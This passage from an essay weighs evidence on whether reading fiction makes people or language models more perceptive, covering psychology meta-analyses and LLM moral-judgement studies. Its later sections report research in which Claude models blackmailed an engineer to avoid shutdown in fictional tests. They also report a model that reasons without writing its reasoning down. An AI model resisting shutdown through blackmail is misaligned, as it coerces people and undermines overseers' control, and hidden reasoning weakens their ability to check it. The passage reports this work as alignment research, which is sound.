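In 2013 the psychologists David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano published five experiments in *Science* that seemed to provide the missing evidence. They gave some people a short piece of literary fiction, and gave others popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing to read. Their main measure was the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes what the person in each photograph is thinking or feeling. On average, those who had read literary fiction scored higher. The samples ranged from 69 to 356 people (Chang 2026, *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*).

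Kidd and Castano's explanation resembled Murdoch's account of free characters. They thought writers of literary fiction leave readers to work out what is going on in a character's mind, while popular fiction mostly offers familiar types.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing this result. Panero and colleagues (2016) combined data from several research groups and found no advantage for literary fiction. Kidd and Castano replied that this team had failed to replicate their methods. Camerer and colleagues (2018) then repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, mostly with much larger samples, and one of Kidd and Castano's was among the eight that did not replicate. Chang also lists a Dutch replication with 160 people that found no reliable improvement, and three American ones, with 478, 381 and 432 people, that found small and inconsistent effects.

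Some results were favourable. In *The Use of "Literary Fiction" to Promote Mentalizing Ability* (2016), 74 people read literary fiction, 67 read nonfiction and 73 read science fiction. The groups had similar scores beforehand, and Chang reports that literary fiction improved readers' ability to work out what others were thinking or feeling.

### Adding the experiments together

When experiments disagree, researchers can combine their results in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise ones. *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2018) combines 14 experiments. On average, fiction readers scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups (*g* ≈ 0.15), where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary.

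Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, combined 70 experiments with more than 11,000 participants and got almost the same figure, 0.14. If scores on the eyes test have a standard deviation of four photographs, that is an advantage of about half a photograph. A randomly chosen fiction reader would do better than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The advantage was 0.23 over people who read nothing, but only 0.10 over people who read nonfiction.

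Even these figures may be too high. The average effect was 0.18 in published experiments and 0.04 in unpublished ones, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The typical experiment had about fifty people in each group. Wimmer and colleagues calculate that, if the true effect is 0.14, an experiment of that size has only an 11% chance of detecting it, and would need about 800 people in each group for an 80% chance. With fifty, a difference has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so small experiments that find a significant effect nearly always exaggerate it. If researchers publish those experiments and not the others, the published average will be too high. Other checks for bias found no clear sign of it, but Wimmer and colleagues still think unpublished failures are a concern.

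Chang's newer meta-analysis finds a larger effect, 0.23 across all outcomes and 0.27 in experiments that measured how well people understood others' thoughts and feelings. But it covers only 12 studies, all from peer-reviewed journals, so unpublished failures couldn't lower the average. Chang also notes that weak and absent effects tend to come from recent experiments that were large or preregistered (the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data). Wimmer and colleagues' estimate is therefore more trustworthy, and the true effect of reading a short passage is probably even smaller than that estimate.

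### Noticing without being asked

Even if the effect on the eyes test were large and reliable, it wouldn't show that readers had become more perceptive in the sense that matters here. Peter, who missed the humiliation at the lunch, might get every photograph right. Nobody at the lunch asked him what the new colleague was feeling, whereas people who take the eyes test know where to look and that there is an emotion to find, and they have the right word in front of them.

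The test also leaves out what Murdoch thought was the main obstacle to seeing others. M, the mother-in-law in her example, wouldn't be jealous of the strangers in the photographs. She might even look at her daughter-in-law D's eyes and correctly choose "playful", while still thinking that playfulness at dinner is vulgar. To see D justly, M has to change her judgment of that playfulness, and choosing one of four words wouldn't show whether she had.

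A perceptive person may also do badly on the test. Joseph, the hospital porter who has never read a novel, notices frightened patients before anyone else does, but he might lose marks because he doesn't know what "aghast" or "despondent" means.

Wimmer and colleagues also looked at outcomes they called moral cognition. The average effect was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.18, so the experiments are compatible with no effect. In one task, participants judged how permissible an action was after learning what the agent expected to happen and what actually happened, so the relevant facts were already highlighted for them. Other measures included reaction times for pairing words with moral or immoral concepts. None of these tasks required participants to notice a detail such as a late laugh, so the result is not direct evidence against the fourth premise.

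Many studies rely on self-reports. In one common questionnaire, people rate how often they take other people's perspectives. Peter would probably rate himself highly, because he takes another person's perspective whenever it occurs to him to do so.

Two of the measures that Wimmer and colleagues list come closer to perceptiveness. In the Interpersonal Perception Task, people watch short videos of social situations and use expressions, gestures and tone of voice to decide which statement about each situation is true. None of the 70 experiments used it. For the other measure, participants watched sad and neutral videos while equipment recorded their pupil size and how long they looked at the actress's eyes. This measures where attention goes without asking participants anything, though someone can look at a sad face for a long time without understanding it. Wimmer's team used it in research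 published in 2022, which they list among the studies that found no effect.

We also learn little from these tests about false alarms, where a reader sees significance that isn't there. A novelist usually has a reason for including a late laugh, but someone at a real lunch may laugh late because he was chewing. Catherine Morland, the heroine of Jane Austen's *Northanger Abbey*, has read so many Gothic novels that she suspects her host of murdering his wife. Wimmer and colleagues describe a similar worry among psychologists, that readers may forget which of their beliefs come from fiction and apply them to the real world. Fewer than a fifth of the comparisons in their meta-analysis of experiments concerned undesirable outcomes, such as prejudice, so the small average benefit doesn't rule out such mistakes.

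### Ten minutes and twenty years

Most of the texts in these experiments were between 1,500 and 6,000 words long, and most participants took the tests soon after reading. Reading a single short text may put people in the mood to think about other minds, an effect psychologists call priming, without improving any lasting ability.

Wimmer and colleagues checked whether longer texts had larger effects, which would suggest that reading works as practice. The longer texts did not have larger effects, which fits the priming explanation better. But nearly all the texts were so short that the comparison is weak evidence about long novels.

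The short experiments also raise a problem for the eyes test, which researchers generally treat as a measure of a fairly stable ability. If ten minutes with a short story can raise someone's score, the score must depend partly on her state of mind at the time, and a higher score is weak evidence that she will notice more next month.

Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of reading narrative fiction on social and moral cognition*, came closer to testing what Murdoch and Nussbaum had in mind. In their first experiment, 340 people read a short piece of narrative fiction, narrative nonfiction or explanatory nonfiction. In the second, 104 people had seven days to read a whole book of one of these kinds, and took tests beforehand, afterwards and a week later. Neither experiment found any difference in social or moral cognition between the three kinds of reading.

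The book experiment matters more, because it let readers become immersed and checked whether any effect lasted. But with about 35 people for each kind of book, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. One week is also much shorter than a lifetime of reading. This result should make a defender of novels only slightly less confident.

A believer in the fourth premise can therefore dismiss most of the failed experiments. Murdoch never claimed that a short story would help anyone choose a word for the expression in a pair of eyes, so its failure to help doesn't count against her. By the same reasoning, her followers can't cite high scores after one passage as evidence that novels make people perceptive. These experiments do little to settle the disagreement between Posner and Nussbaum about long novels, or to refute someone who thinks that years of novels make people *less* perceptive because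 they get used to narrators who explain what everyone feels.

### What lifelong readers are like

Researchers can't randomly assign people to read novels for twenty years, so they look instead at how much people have already read. People may exaggerate if asked directly. Castano and colleagues describe the usual alternative in *Exposure to Literary Fiction Is Associated With Lower Psychological Essentialism* (2021). Participants mark the names on a list that they recognise as authors, and researchers use the number of fiction writers they recognise as a measure of how much fiction they have read. Such lists normally include invented names to catch people who guess.

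In a second meta-analysis, of 114 studies with about 30,000 people, Wimmer and colleagues found that people who had read more fiction also tended to do better on many kinds of test. The correlation coefficient, *r*, is 0 when two things have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. It was 0.11 for empathy and 0.09 for working out what others think or feel. Squaring these values shows that about 1% of the variation in each ability is associated with how much fiction people had read. For moral cognition, *r* was 0.08, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach*, Wimmer, Currie and Friend (2021) studied 150 students and found no evidence that those who had read more fiction had better social or moral cognition.

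The link with verbal ability was much stronger, at 0.43. This suggests one way reading could be correlated with good scores without making anyone perceptive. People with large vocabularies probably enjoy novels more and are also more likely to know the words in the eyes test.

Perceptiveness could also lead people to read novels. Anna may read them because she has always been curious about people, and may find *Middlemarch* gripping for the same reason that she noticed the new colleague's face. A correlation between reading novels and being perceptive would not show which caused the other.

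Or a third factor may explain both reading and empathy. A girl whose mother read to her every night and asked at supper how her friends were feeling might grow up well read and perceptive even if the books contributed nothing to her perceptiveness. Researchers can adjust statistically for such influences, and Chang lists a Canadian study of 252 people in which the link between fiction and empathy remained after adjustment. But they can adjust only for what they have measured, and few know how participants' parents talked to them about feelings. Chang relies on correlations like these in rating as moderate the evidence that long-term reading works better than a single session. The correlations can't support that conclusion because they don't show that long-term reading has any effect.

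Studies that follow people over time would help. If two groups were equally perceptive at fifteen, and the group that read many more novels was more perceptive by twenty-five, their perceptiveness at fifteen couldn't explain the difference, but the influence of a curious friend or a good teacher still could.

A better test would randomly assign people to a longer course of reading. Nursing students, for example, could spend a year in a compulsory seminar, half reading long novels and half reading the history of medicine. Some months later, without any hint that something might be wrong, each student would watch films of conversations on a ward and describe what she would do next. In some films a patient would be hiding his fear, and in others he would just be tired, so the researchers could count false alarms. In the 1980s Muriel Bebeau and her colleagues developed a test along these lines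 for dental students, who listened to recorded conversations and responded as if they were the dentist.

Such a trial wouldn't have to be enormous, because an effect as small as 0.14 would hardly matter to how well anyone lives. If reading novels for a year has as large an effect as its defenders suggest, say 0.5, about 64 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers could also test Posner's preference for learning about people by dealing with them, by adding a third group that spent the same hours talking with patients.

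## What language models pick up from text

Engineers choose everything a language model reads, which nobody can do for a person over twenty years. They can train two models from scratch on the same amount of text, include novels for only one of them, and compare the results. This should make it easier to find out what novels do for a model than for a person, as long as researchers test the right ability.

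### A record of what someone noticed

A novelist describing the office lunch would leave out the cutlery, the weather and most of the conversation, but keep the late laugh. Her page would record what a perceptive person thought worth mentioning, and pretraining text includes many pages like it. A model is trained to predict them word by word, and it will usually predict better if it has some way of tracking what matters to which character.

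*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) quotes a sentence from Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love* that shows how predicting words could teach a model about people: "He clenched his jaw tight, a telltale sign he wanted to argue." Sean is at Mia's hospital bedside, and she has just told him to leave and get some rest. Suppose a model has to predict the word after "wanted to". Grammar allows "dance" and "sleep" as well as "argue". A model that has learned only grammar and word frequencies might give "argue" a probability of 0.01, for a penalty of 4.6. A model that has also picked up that people clench their jaws when they hold back an objection, and that Sean might object to what Mia has just said, might give it 0.3, for a penalty of 1.2. These numbers are invented, but pretraining does adjust a model towards lower penalties over billions of words.

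Tetreault makes the prediction fairly easy by explaining what the jaw means. A subtler novelist might write only that the new colleague laughed a moment after the others, and have him resign forty pages later. To predict the resignation, a model would have to connect it with the laugh without the narrator's explanation. This is better practice at picking out what matters, but making the connection only slightly lowers the model's penalty on a few words much later in the text.

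Novelists also leave out details they consider unimportant, such as the sound of cutlery at a lunch, so a model trained on novels gets only the details they kept. It could learn from this that every detail mentioned is important. That rule works well for novels but is unreliable in real life, where a late laugh at lunch may mean nothing. Models also train on forum posts and transcripts, which reduces this risk because they are full of details that don't matter.

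### Adding novels to an encyclopedia

Roland and So compared two models built on the design of BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They trained one on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia. For the other, they replaced 500 million of those words with text from novels on the website Smashwords. Collections of this kind are mostly commercial fiction, such as romance and fantasy.

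On Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen, the model without novels did slightly better, correctly guessing 65% of hidden words compared with 63% for the model with novels. The model with novels was still better at about two dozen words, including pronouns such as "she", "him" and "you", and words such as "know", "want", "eyes", "asks" and "could", but it was worse at some first names, such as "Michelle". A pronoun usually refers to someone the text has already introduced, so Roland and So conclude that fiction improved the model's ability to track who is who over a stretch of text.

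The gap was much larger on unseen novels, 66% against 54%. On average, the model trained on novels gave the right word about twice as much probability as the other model did. Roland and So then selected, from each of fifty authors, the passage where training on fiction had helped most. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point in the story. Typically, one character judged from a face or gesture what another wanted, as Mia does with Sean's jaw. The sentences the two models generated differed in a similar way. The Wikipedia model produced sentences about elections and pop charts, while about half of the other model's sentences included dialogue, such as "wait. our man died?"

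This is good evidence that a model picks up something from fiction about wanting, knowing and reading faces that it doesn't get from an encyclopedia. It is weaker evidence about novels in particular, because Wikipedia contains very little conversation. Roland and So didn't train a model on interviews or advice columns, and half a billion words of those might have improved its handling of many of the same words.

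The results also don't show that the model became better at picking out what matters morally. Victor, the thief who befriends lonely widows, would be excellent at predicting "want". Peter, who missed the humiliation at the lunch, would do quite well too, because he wasn't confused about who was who or what people generally want.

### Why developers wanted books

*The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) describes court documents from a lawsuit against Meta that show how much the company valued books as training data. In one internal exchange, staff called books "actually more important than web data", and they went ahead with a plan to obtain them despite rating it a "medium-high legal risk". One collection that Meta used contained roughly 60,000 works of fiction, from works by Nobel Prize winners to Dungeons & Dragons tie-ins.

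Although language models are trained on a lot of fiction, they still struggle to write a compelling novel. Elkins cites an analysis by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories from a single model. Most had the same plot, in which someone who lives in or returns to a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition.

One of Elkins's explanations bears on perceptiveness. Fiction often changes the importance of details the reader has already passed. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Wickham is evasive from early on, but Elizabeth sees what his evasiveness means only after Darcy's letter. Elkins calls this *informational revaluation* and thinks models do it unreliably. In discussing plots, she also mentions a test in which models had to verify claims about whole novels. They averaged 59.8% when a single sentence could settle the claim and 41.6% when it took evidence from across the book.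 The models tested are old now, and the test measured how well they understood a whole book, not whether they revalued earlier details.

She also notes that the court documents show developers valued large collections of books, but don't show that fiction in particular made any model better.

Language models' weakness as novelists isn't strong evidence that they miss what matters. Joseph, the hospital porter who notices frightened patients, probably couldn't write a novel either. Elkins adds that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people prompt it and set it up, so some of models' apparent limits may come from the prompts.

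### Cases with the work already done

To test directly whether a model can pick out what matters morally, researchers have to give it cases. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) complain that nearly all the available cases are pre-highlighted, meaning that the writing already points to what matters. In their account, the writer keeps only details whose moral importance is obvious, describes them with verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and frames the story as a dilemma that ends in a question. She cuts anything striking but irrelevant, such as the weather. She can also count on readers to assume that whatever is left matters, since people don't normally mention things for no reason.

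Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what further information would help. They then ran two experiments, both with GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3.

The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research. The models and 22 members of the public answered questions covering the five abilities. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each ability. From these choices the researchers calculated a score for each model, with the public's score set at zero. If *d* is the difference between two scores, the higher scorer should win a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*). A score of 0.33 therefore means that people would prefer the model's answer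 to the human one about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers wanted cases that mixed important features with irrelevant details. They took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them, partly to remove morally loaded words. An independent expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12. This time professional philosophers also answered, and 586 people judged. The table lists every model that differed significantly from the public, with its score where the researchers report one.

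| Ability | 12 published cases | 12 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | Better: GPT-4o (0.33), o1 (0.24), DeepSeek V3 (0.17), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.14) | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21), DeepSeek V3 (−0.14) |
| Weighing them | Better: GPT-4o (0.28), o1 (0.25), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.18) | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.34), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.17) |
| Giving reasons | Better: GPT-4o (0.18) | None |
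| Reaching a judgement | Better: Llama 3.3 (0.20) | None |
| Recognising missing information | Better: DeepSeek V3 (0.22), Llama 3.3 (0.20), GPT-4o (0.17), Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.16) | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

On the published cases, no model did worse than the public on any of the five abilities. On the new ones, three models did worse at identifying the relevant features, though they still gave reasons and reached judgements about as well as people did. One would expect this if those models had relied on the highlighting. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the abilities, which suggests that training in moral theory doesn't help much with such tasks, or that lay judges don't reward it.

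But the differences are fairly small. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the lowest score, would win about 41% of its comparisons with the human answers. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people on the new cases, so the experiment doesn't show a weakness common to all language models.

The human answers were also better than typical ones, because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several for each case, preferring those with thoughtful and persuasive explanations. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less damning. Different people wrote the human answers in the two experiments, and those answers mark zero on the scale. A model could therefore fall below zero in the second experiment because the people were better, even if the model was no worse.

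GPT-4o may have had an advantage on cases it had rewritten. The researchers acknowledge that judges may have responded to the style of the answers as well as their content. But a general dislike of the way models write can't easily explain the reversal, because the same models did well in the first experiment.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so the scores are poor evidence about today's models. The lesson about method still applies to newer models, because a high score on pre-highlighted cases doesn't show whether a model can manage without the highlighting.

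Even the new cases don't quite test perceptiveness, because the researchers told the models to look for morally relevant features, whereas nobody had told Peter to at the lunch. A closer test would place the lunch within another task. For example, researchers could give a model a transcript of the whole lunch hour, including the late laugh, and ask it to draft the manager's emails for the afternoon. They would check whether it suggested speaking with the new colleague, and would include other lunches with only friendly teasing to count false alarms.

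### Details that should make no difference

A perceptive judge also has to ignore irrelevant details. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this by putting short passages before moral questions. Some passages were pleasant (a picnic), some neutral (getting ready for work) and some unpleasant (a foul smell). The researchers removed passages about serious events, such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from ordinary duties.

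In one set of questions, the model had to choose between two actions, one of which was often clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver. In these clear cases, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, would choose the right action by an average of more than 30 percentage points. Most of that drop came from adding any passage at all. Pleasant and neutral passages also lowered the probability, and in every model tested, unpleasant passages lowered it by at most slightly over 10 points more than neutral ones did.

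The mood of the passage had a clearer effect on the other small models. When Qwen3-4B judged whether everyday actions were wrong, unpleasant passages raised the probability of "It's wrong" by over 20 points compared with no passage, and by over 15 compared with a neutral one. GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four models, was less affected. Unpleasant passages made it somewhat less likely to choose the right action in clear cases, but had no reliable effect on how it judged other people. Unpleasant pictures, tested on two of the small models, had much weaker effects than unpleasant passages.

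Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't consistently help. Having a model reason in writing before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one case, Qwen3-4B's written reasoning brought up an earlier passage about an untidy roommate and suggested that the user might be in a bad mood. That would be sensible if the task were to predict what a person might do next, but the model was asked which action to choose.

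Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories of bad experiences in the training text often excuse bad behaviour. If they are right, fiction may contribute to this fault, because characters in novels often behave worse after a bad day and a model trained on novels would likely learn to predict this. People's behaviour also varies with their circumstances. Psychologists have reported that shoppers are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and that people are less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute how much we can conclude from such experiments.

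### Inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for the parts that produce its moral judgements. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, searched 14 models that anyone can download. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally, while others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. For each pair, they took the output that one part of the model produced for one phrase, inserted it while the model processed the other, and checked whether the model's verdict changed. They concentrated on attention heads, the parts that carry out what engineers call "attention".

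In all 14 models, the attention heads that contributed most to moral verdicts contributed about the same share to the other verdicts. The models could still distinguish the standards behind the verdicts. When they were asked what a phrase was a matter of, their preferred answer matched that of human annotators 81 to 92% of the time.

The models' lack of a separate moral part doesn't show that their judgements aren't really moral. Psychologists disagree about whether people have such a part. Murdoch also didn't separate moral words sharply from other words. M, the mother-in-law in her example, judged D with words like "vulgar" and "noisy", which have as much to do with manners and taste as with morals.

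Liga and colleagues also looked for patterns of activity that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of those they found responded to the word "morally" in the prompt, and much less to what the phrase was about. A researcher could therefore mistake a model's response to a cue for a sense of what matters. The phrases are also far shorter than any scene in a novel, and each pair differs only in the words that decide the verdict. The experiment therefore shows how a model judges a feature that stands out, but very little about how it would find one that doesn't.

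### Training on dilemmas and on stories

If reading is a kind of practice, researchers should be able to give a model more of it and see what improves. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma model, citing Nussbaum in support of using literature. A larger model extracted dilemmas from four classic novels, and a logic program kept the 156 in which no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The small model wrote eight answers at a time to each dilemma, arguing from an assigned theory such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics. It then compared its answers in pairs, and training made answers like the winners more likely.

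The model became more decisive after training. When the researchers reversed the order of the options in ambiguous cases it hadn't been trained on, it changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before training. Hedged, indirect advice fell from 25.5% of its answers to 6.2%, and it used "must" and "should" more often.

Training did not improve the model's judgement. In one test, it read accounts of everyday conflicts from both sides. It sided with the narrator 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% afterwards, which is no real change. After training, it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, and its accuracy at choosing a fable's moral from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

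Siding with whoever tells the story resembles the fault George Eliot corrects in *Middlemarch* when she turns from Dorothea to Casaubon. One might have hoped that dilemmas from novels would help correct this tendency.

The researchers also trained a copy of the model on invented dilemmas. It became just as consistent as the copy trained on literature, but sided with the storyteller 4.6 points more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues don't credit the novels with this difference, because another copy, trained on the same literary dilemmas with a technical change to the training method, also sided with the storyteller more often, by 3.7 points. The only effect they attribute to the literary dilemmas is more direct advice.

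None of this is much evidence about reading novels, because the model didn't practise by reading any. It received a summary that already identified the two conflicting duties. A person who knew *The Golden Bowl* only as "a daughter must choose between her marriage and her father" wouldn't have practised anything Nussbaum thought the novel could teach.

Stories had a clearer effect in research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Some of its earlier models had behaved badly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues suggest that the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. It had probably learned this from science fiction, where AIs often behave badly. In support,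 they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

If stories helped cause the problem, different stories might reduce it. The researchers had a model write fiction about AIs that act in line with Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. One batch of about 12,000 stories showed characters setting boundaries or staying calm in hard conversations, and described their reasons and feelings as well as their actions. Many of these stories described ordinary but difficult conversations with users, and they weren't about blackmail. Adding them to other training documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In another experiment, a large set of documents about the constitution, emphasising such stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

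Examples of good behaviour alone did much less. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI faced scenarios like those in the tests and refused to misbehave. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers conclude that a model needs the reasons for an action as well as the action. They say they used fiction because a narrator can easily supply those reasons.

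This is the best evidence here that stories can change what a model does in situations unlike those in the stories. The pattern fits Booth's expectation that bad company in books would do as much harm as good company does good. But the researchers aren't sure what made the stories work. They think the emphasis on psychological health was important, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough. The stories also aren't novels in Nussbaum's sense. A model wrote them to illustrate a set of principles, so they resemble the "crystalline" fiction that Murdoch distrusted, in which characters exist to carry a message.

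The tests also measure conduct rather than perceptiveness. A model that considers blackmailing an engineer doesn't have to work out what matters in the scene, because the threat and the victim are obvious. In this respect, what the model gained from the stories is closer to better desires, or at least better behaviour, than to better perception.

It is uncertain how far such improvements carry over, even for conduct. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that training on scenarios like the tests improved the test results but not the model's behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. The results with stories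 may therefore be an exception. The fourth premise raises the same doubt about human readers.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable way to find out what it has picked up. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The late laugh may affect such a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. To find out, researchers would have to compare what the model does with and without the laugh in the transcript.

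## Whether text alone could be enough

The text premise is that a system trained on text alone can acquire what a reader acquires from a novel. Tests can show what a particular model has picked up, but the premise is about what is possible. If a model misses the late laugh today, that doesn't refute the premise, because a later model may catch it. Success doesn't quite confirm it either, because developers now also train their best models on images and on people's ratings of the models' answers. Those ratings give a model information that no book can, because they show how someone reacted to what it wrote.

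The premise may also hold for some of the six things a reader might acquire and fail for others.

### Statements and concepts

True statements are the easiest case, since a model can tell a user that cold people are often frightened and give Casaubon as an example. The serious doubt is whether the model means anything by that sentence. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, recall a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus eavesdrops on the messages that two people send through an undersea cable. The octopus may learn which messages tend to follow which, but it has never seen anything the messages are about. A defender of the text premise can answer that Ruth, the reader of *Middlemarch*, knows Victorian clergymen only from print and still has beliefs about them. Ruth has met other men, though,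 so her case is only partly like the octopus's. Even if the model means nothing by its sentence, a user can learn something true from it.

In the case of concepts, the best argument for the premise is the number of examples in pretraining text. The word "cruel" appears there in a vast range of situations, mostly used by people who could see what was cruel about them. But Murdoch thought that people learn such words by using them while attending to particular things, and that they understand one another only if they share some of those contexts.

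The earlier argument about thick concepts suggests a way to decide. According to that argument, someone who saw nothing bad in cruelty couldn't keep telling cruel jokes from harmless ones in new cases. If a model can keep doing this, then either it has some grasp of what is bad about cruelty, or the argument is wrong and a system can use the word "cruel" well without that grasp. A sceptic could say that the model merely copies the verdicts of people who do understand. That would explain its success on jokes like the ones those people discussed, but not on jokes of a new kind.

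### What the words leave out

Novels record what perceptive people noticed, so the skill of noticing looks learnable too. But words often leave out what a listener most needs to know. Suppose that when Clara's friend Ben phones and says he's fine, he means it half the time, and the other half he is hoping for company. The uncertainty about his meaning (M) given his words (U) is then one bit. Cheng and Cotterell split such uncertainty into two parts, where C is the context:

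H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes. Clara knows that Ben's brother died in March and that Ben never phones in the afternoon, so she has very little uncertainty left. A system that has only the words "I'm fine" will be right half the time, however much text it has read. With *k* possible meanings, where *k* is greater than two, its chance *p* of being right can't exceed 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(*p*)] / log(*k* − 1), where H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right.

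Cheng and Cotterell tested this on Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and one was missing from about a fifth of the 905,000 lines. The researchers gave six models each line without the scene and trained a small network to recover the pronoun from the model's internal activity. By the formula, the highest possible accuracy was about 93%. The models did little better than the 85% that anyone could get by copying the pronoun where there was one and guessing "I" elsewhere. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and a bigger one might get closer to 93% but couldn't exceed it.

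This proof limits what anyone can get from a given passage, but not what a system can learn from text in general, because a writer can describe the context. A novelist who wanted readers to understand Ben would mention the afternoon and the brother, and a model would then have the same sentences as a human reader.

The limit matters more when people ask a model about their own lives. If Peter told an assistant about the office lunch, he would describe a nice lunch and leave out the late laugh. Even a perfectly perceptive model couldn't find the humiliation in his account. Models compared well with people at recognising missing information in the tests by Kilov and colleagues, so the assistant could ask how the new colleague took the joke, but Peter would probably answer that the colleague had laughed.

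### Readers who have lived

Human readers draw on their own experience when they read a novel. A reader who comes to Casaubon's "small hungry shivering self" in *Middlemarch* can recognise something she has felt, perhaps before an interview, and George Eliot only has to remind her of it. A language model can connect the phrase only with other text.

Yet readers also learn from books about lives they have never led. A man may learn from novels what a stillbirth can do to a marriage, and a fourteen-year-old may learn about disappointment in middle age. They probably do this by building on smaller losses of their own, which a model can't do, but noticing something often doesn't require a similar experience. A woman blind from birth may know from other people's talk that mourners in her country don't wear scarlet. If she hears that a widow wore scarlet to the funeral, she can tell that the widow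 was making a point, without ever having seen a colour. She does know grief and anger at first hand, so her case shows only that someone can do without one kind of experience, not all of them.

Aristotle thought that young people lack practical wisdom because it concerns particulars, which become familiar only through experience. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, find this encouraging, since machines can also improve by going through realistic cases. A model trained on novels has processed more accounts of unhappy husbands than any human reader. But it hasn't formed an opinion of a real person, then visited him and found out that it was wrong. Novels offer a substitute, because the plot often reveals which character judged correctly, but the novelist decides who was right and may be wrong about people.

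Part of this objection depends on whether models are conscious. If knowing what grief is like requires having felt something, then a system that feels nothing can't know it, whatever it reads. The objection is weaker against the skill of noticing, because people can know what stage fright is like and still miss it in a colleague. Text alone could plausibly be enough for that skill whether or not models feel anything, though mainly where someone has put the relevant details into words.

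### Care with nothing at stake

The best case that a model could acquire care comes from Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026). The researchers found 171 patterns of internal activity that represented emotion concepts such as frustration and desperation. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation and suppressed the one for calm, the model's rate of blackmail in a scenario set at a fictional company rose from 22% to 72%. The opposite change reduced it to zero. So the model's representations of emotions affected what it did as well as what it could describe. If a representation of someone's distress similarly made a model more likely to help, the model would have a good part of what we call care.

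The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think this falls short of emotion. A frightened person interprets the situation as dangerous, and her fear also reorganises her thinking for a while, narrowing her attention and speeding up her decisions. They find some evidence of this kind of interpretation in Claude but argue that a model's fixed sequence of calculations doesn't allow for the reorganisation. They don't think emotion requires a body or conscious feeling, and point out that a group can share a fear that no single body contains.

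Their argument is partly an inference from how models work, and may be too quick. The sequence is fixed, but the model also reads what it has already written, so one panicky passage can affect everything after it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did. This is only an association, but researchers could measure whether such passages narrow what a model takes into account.

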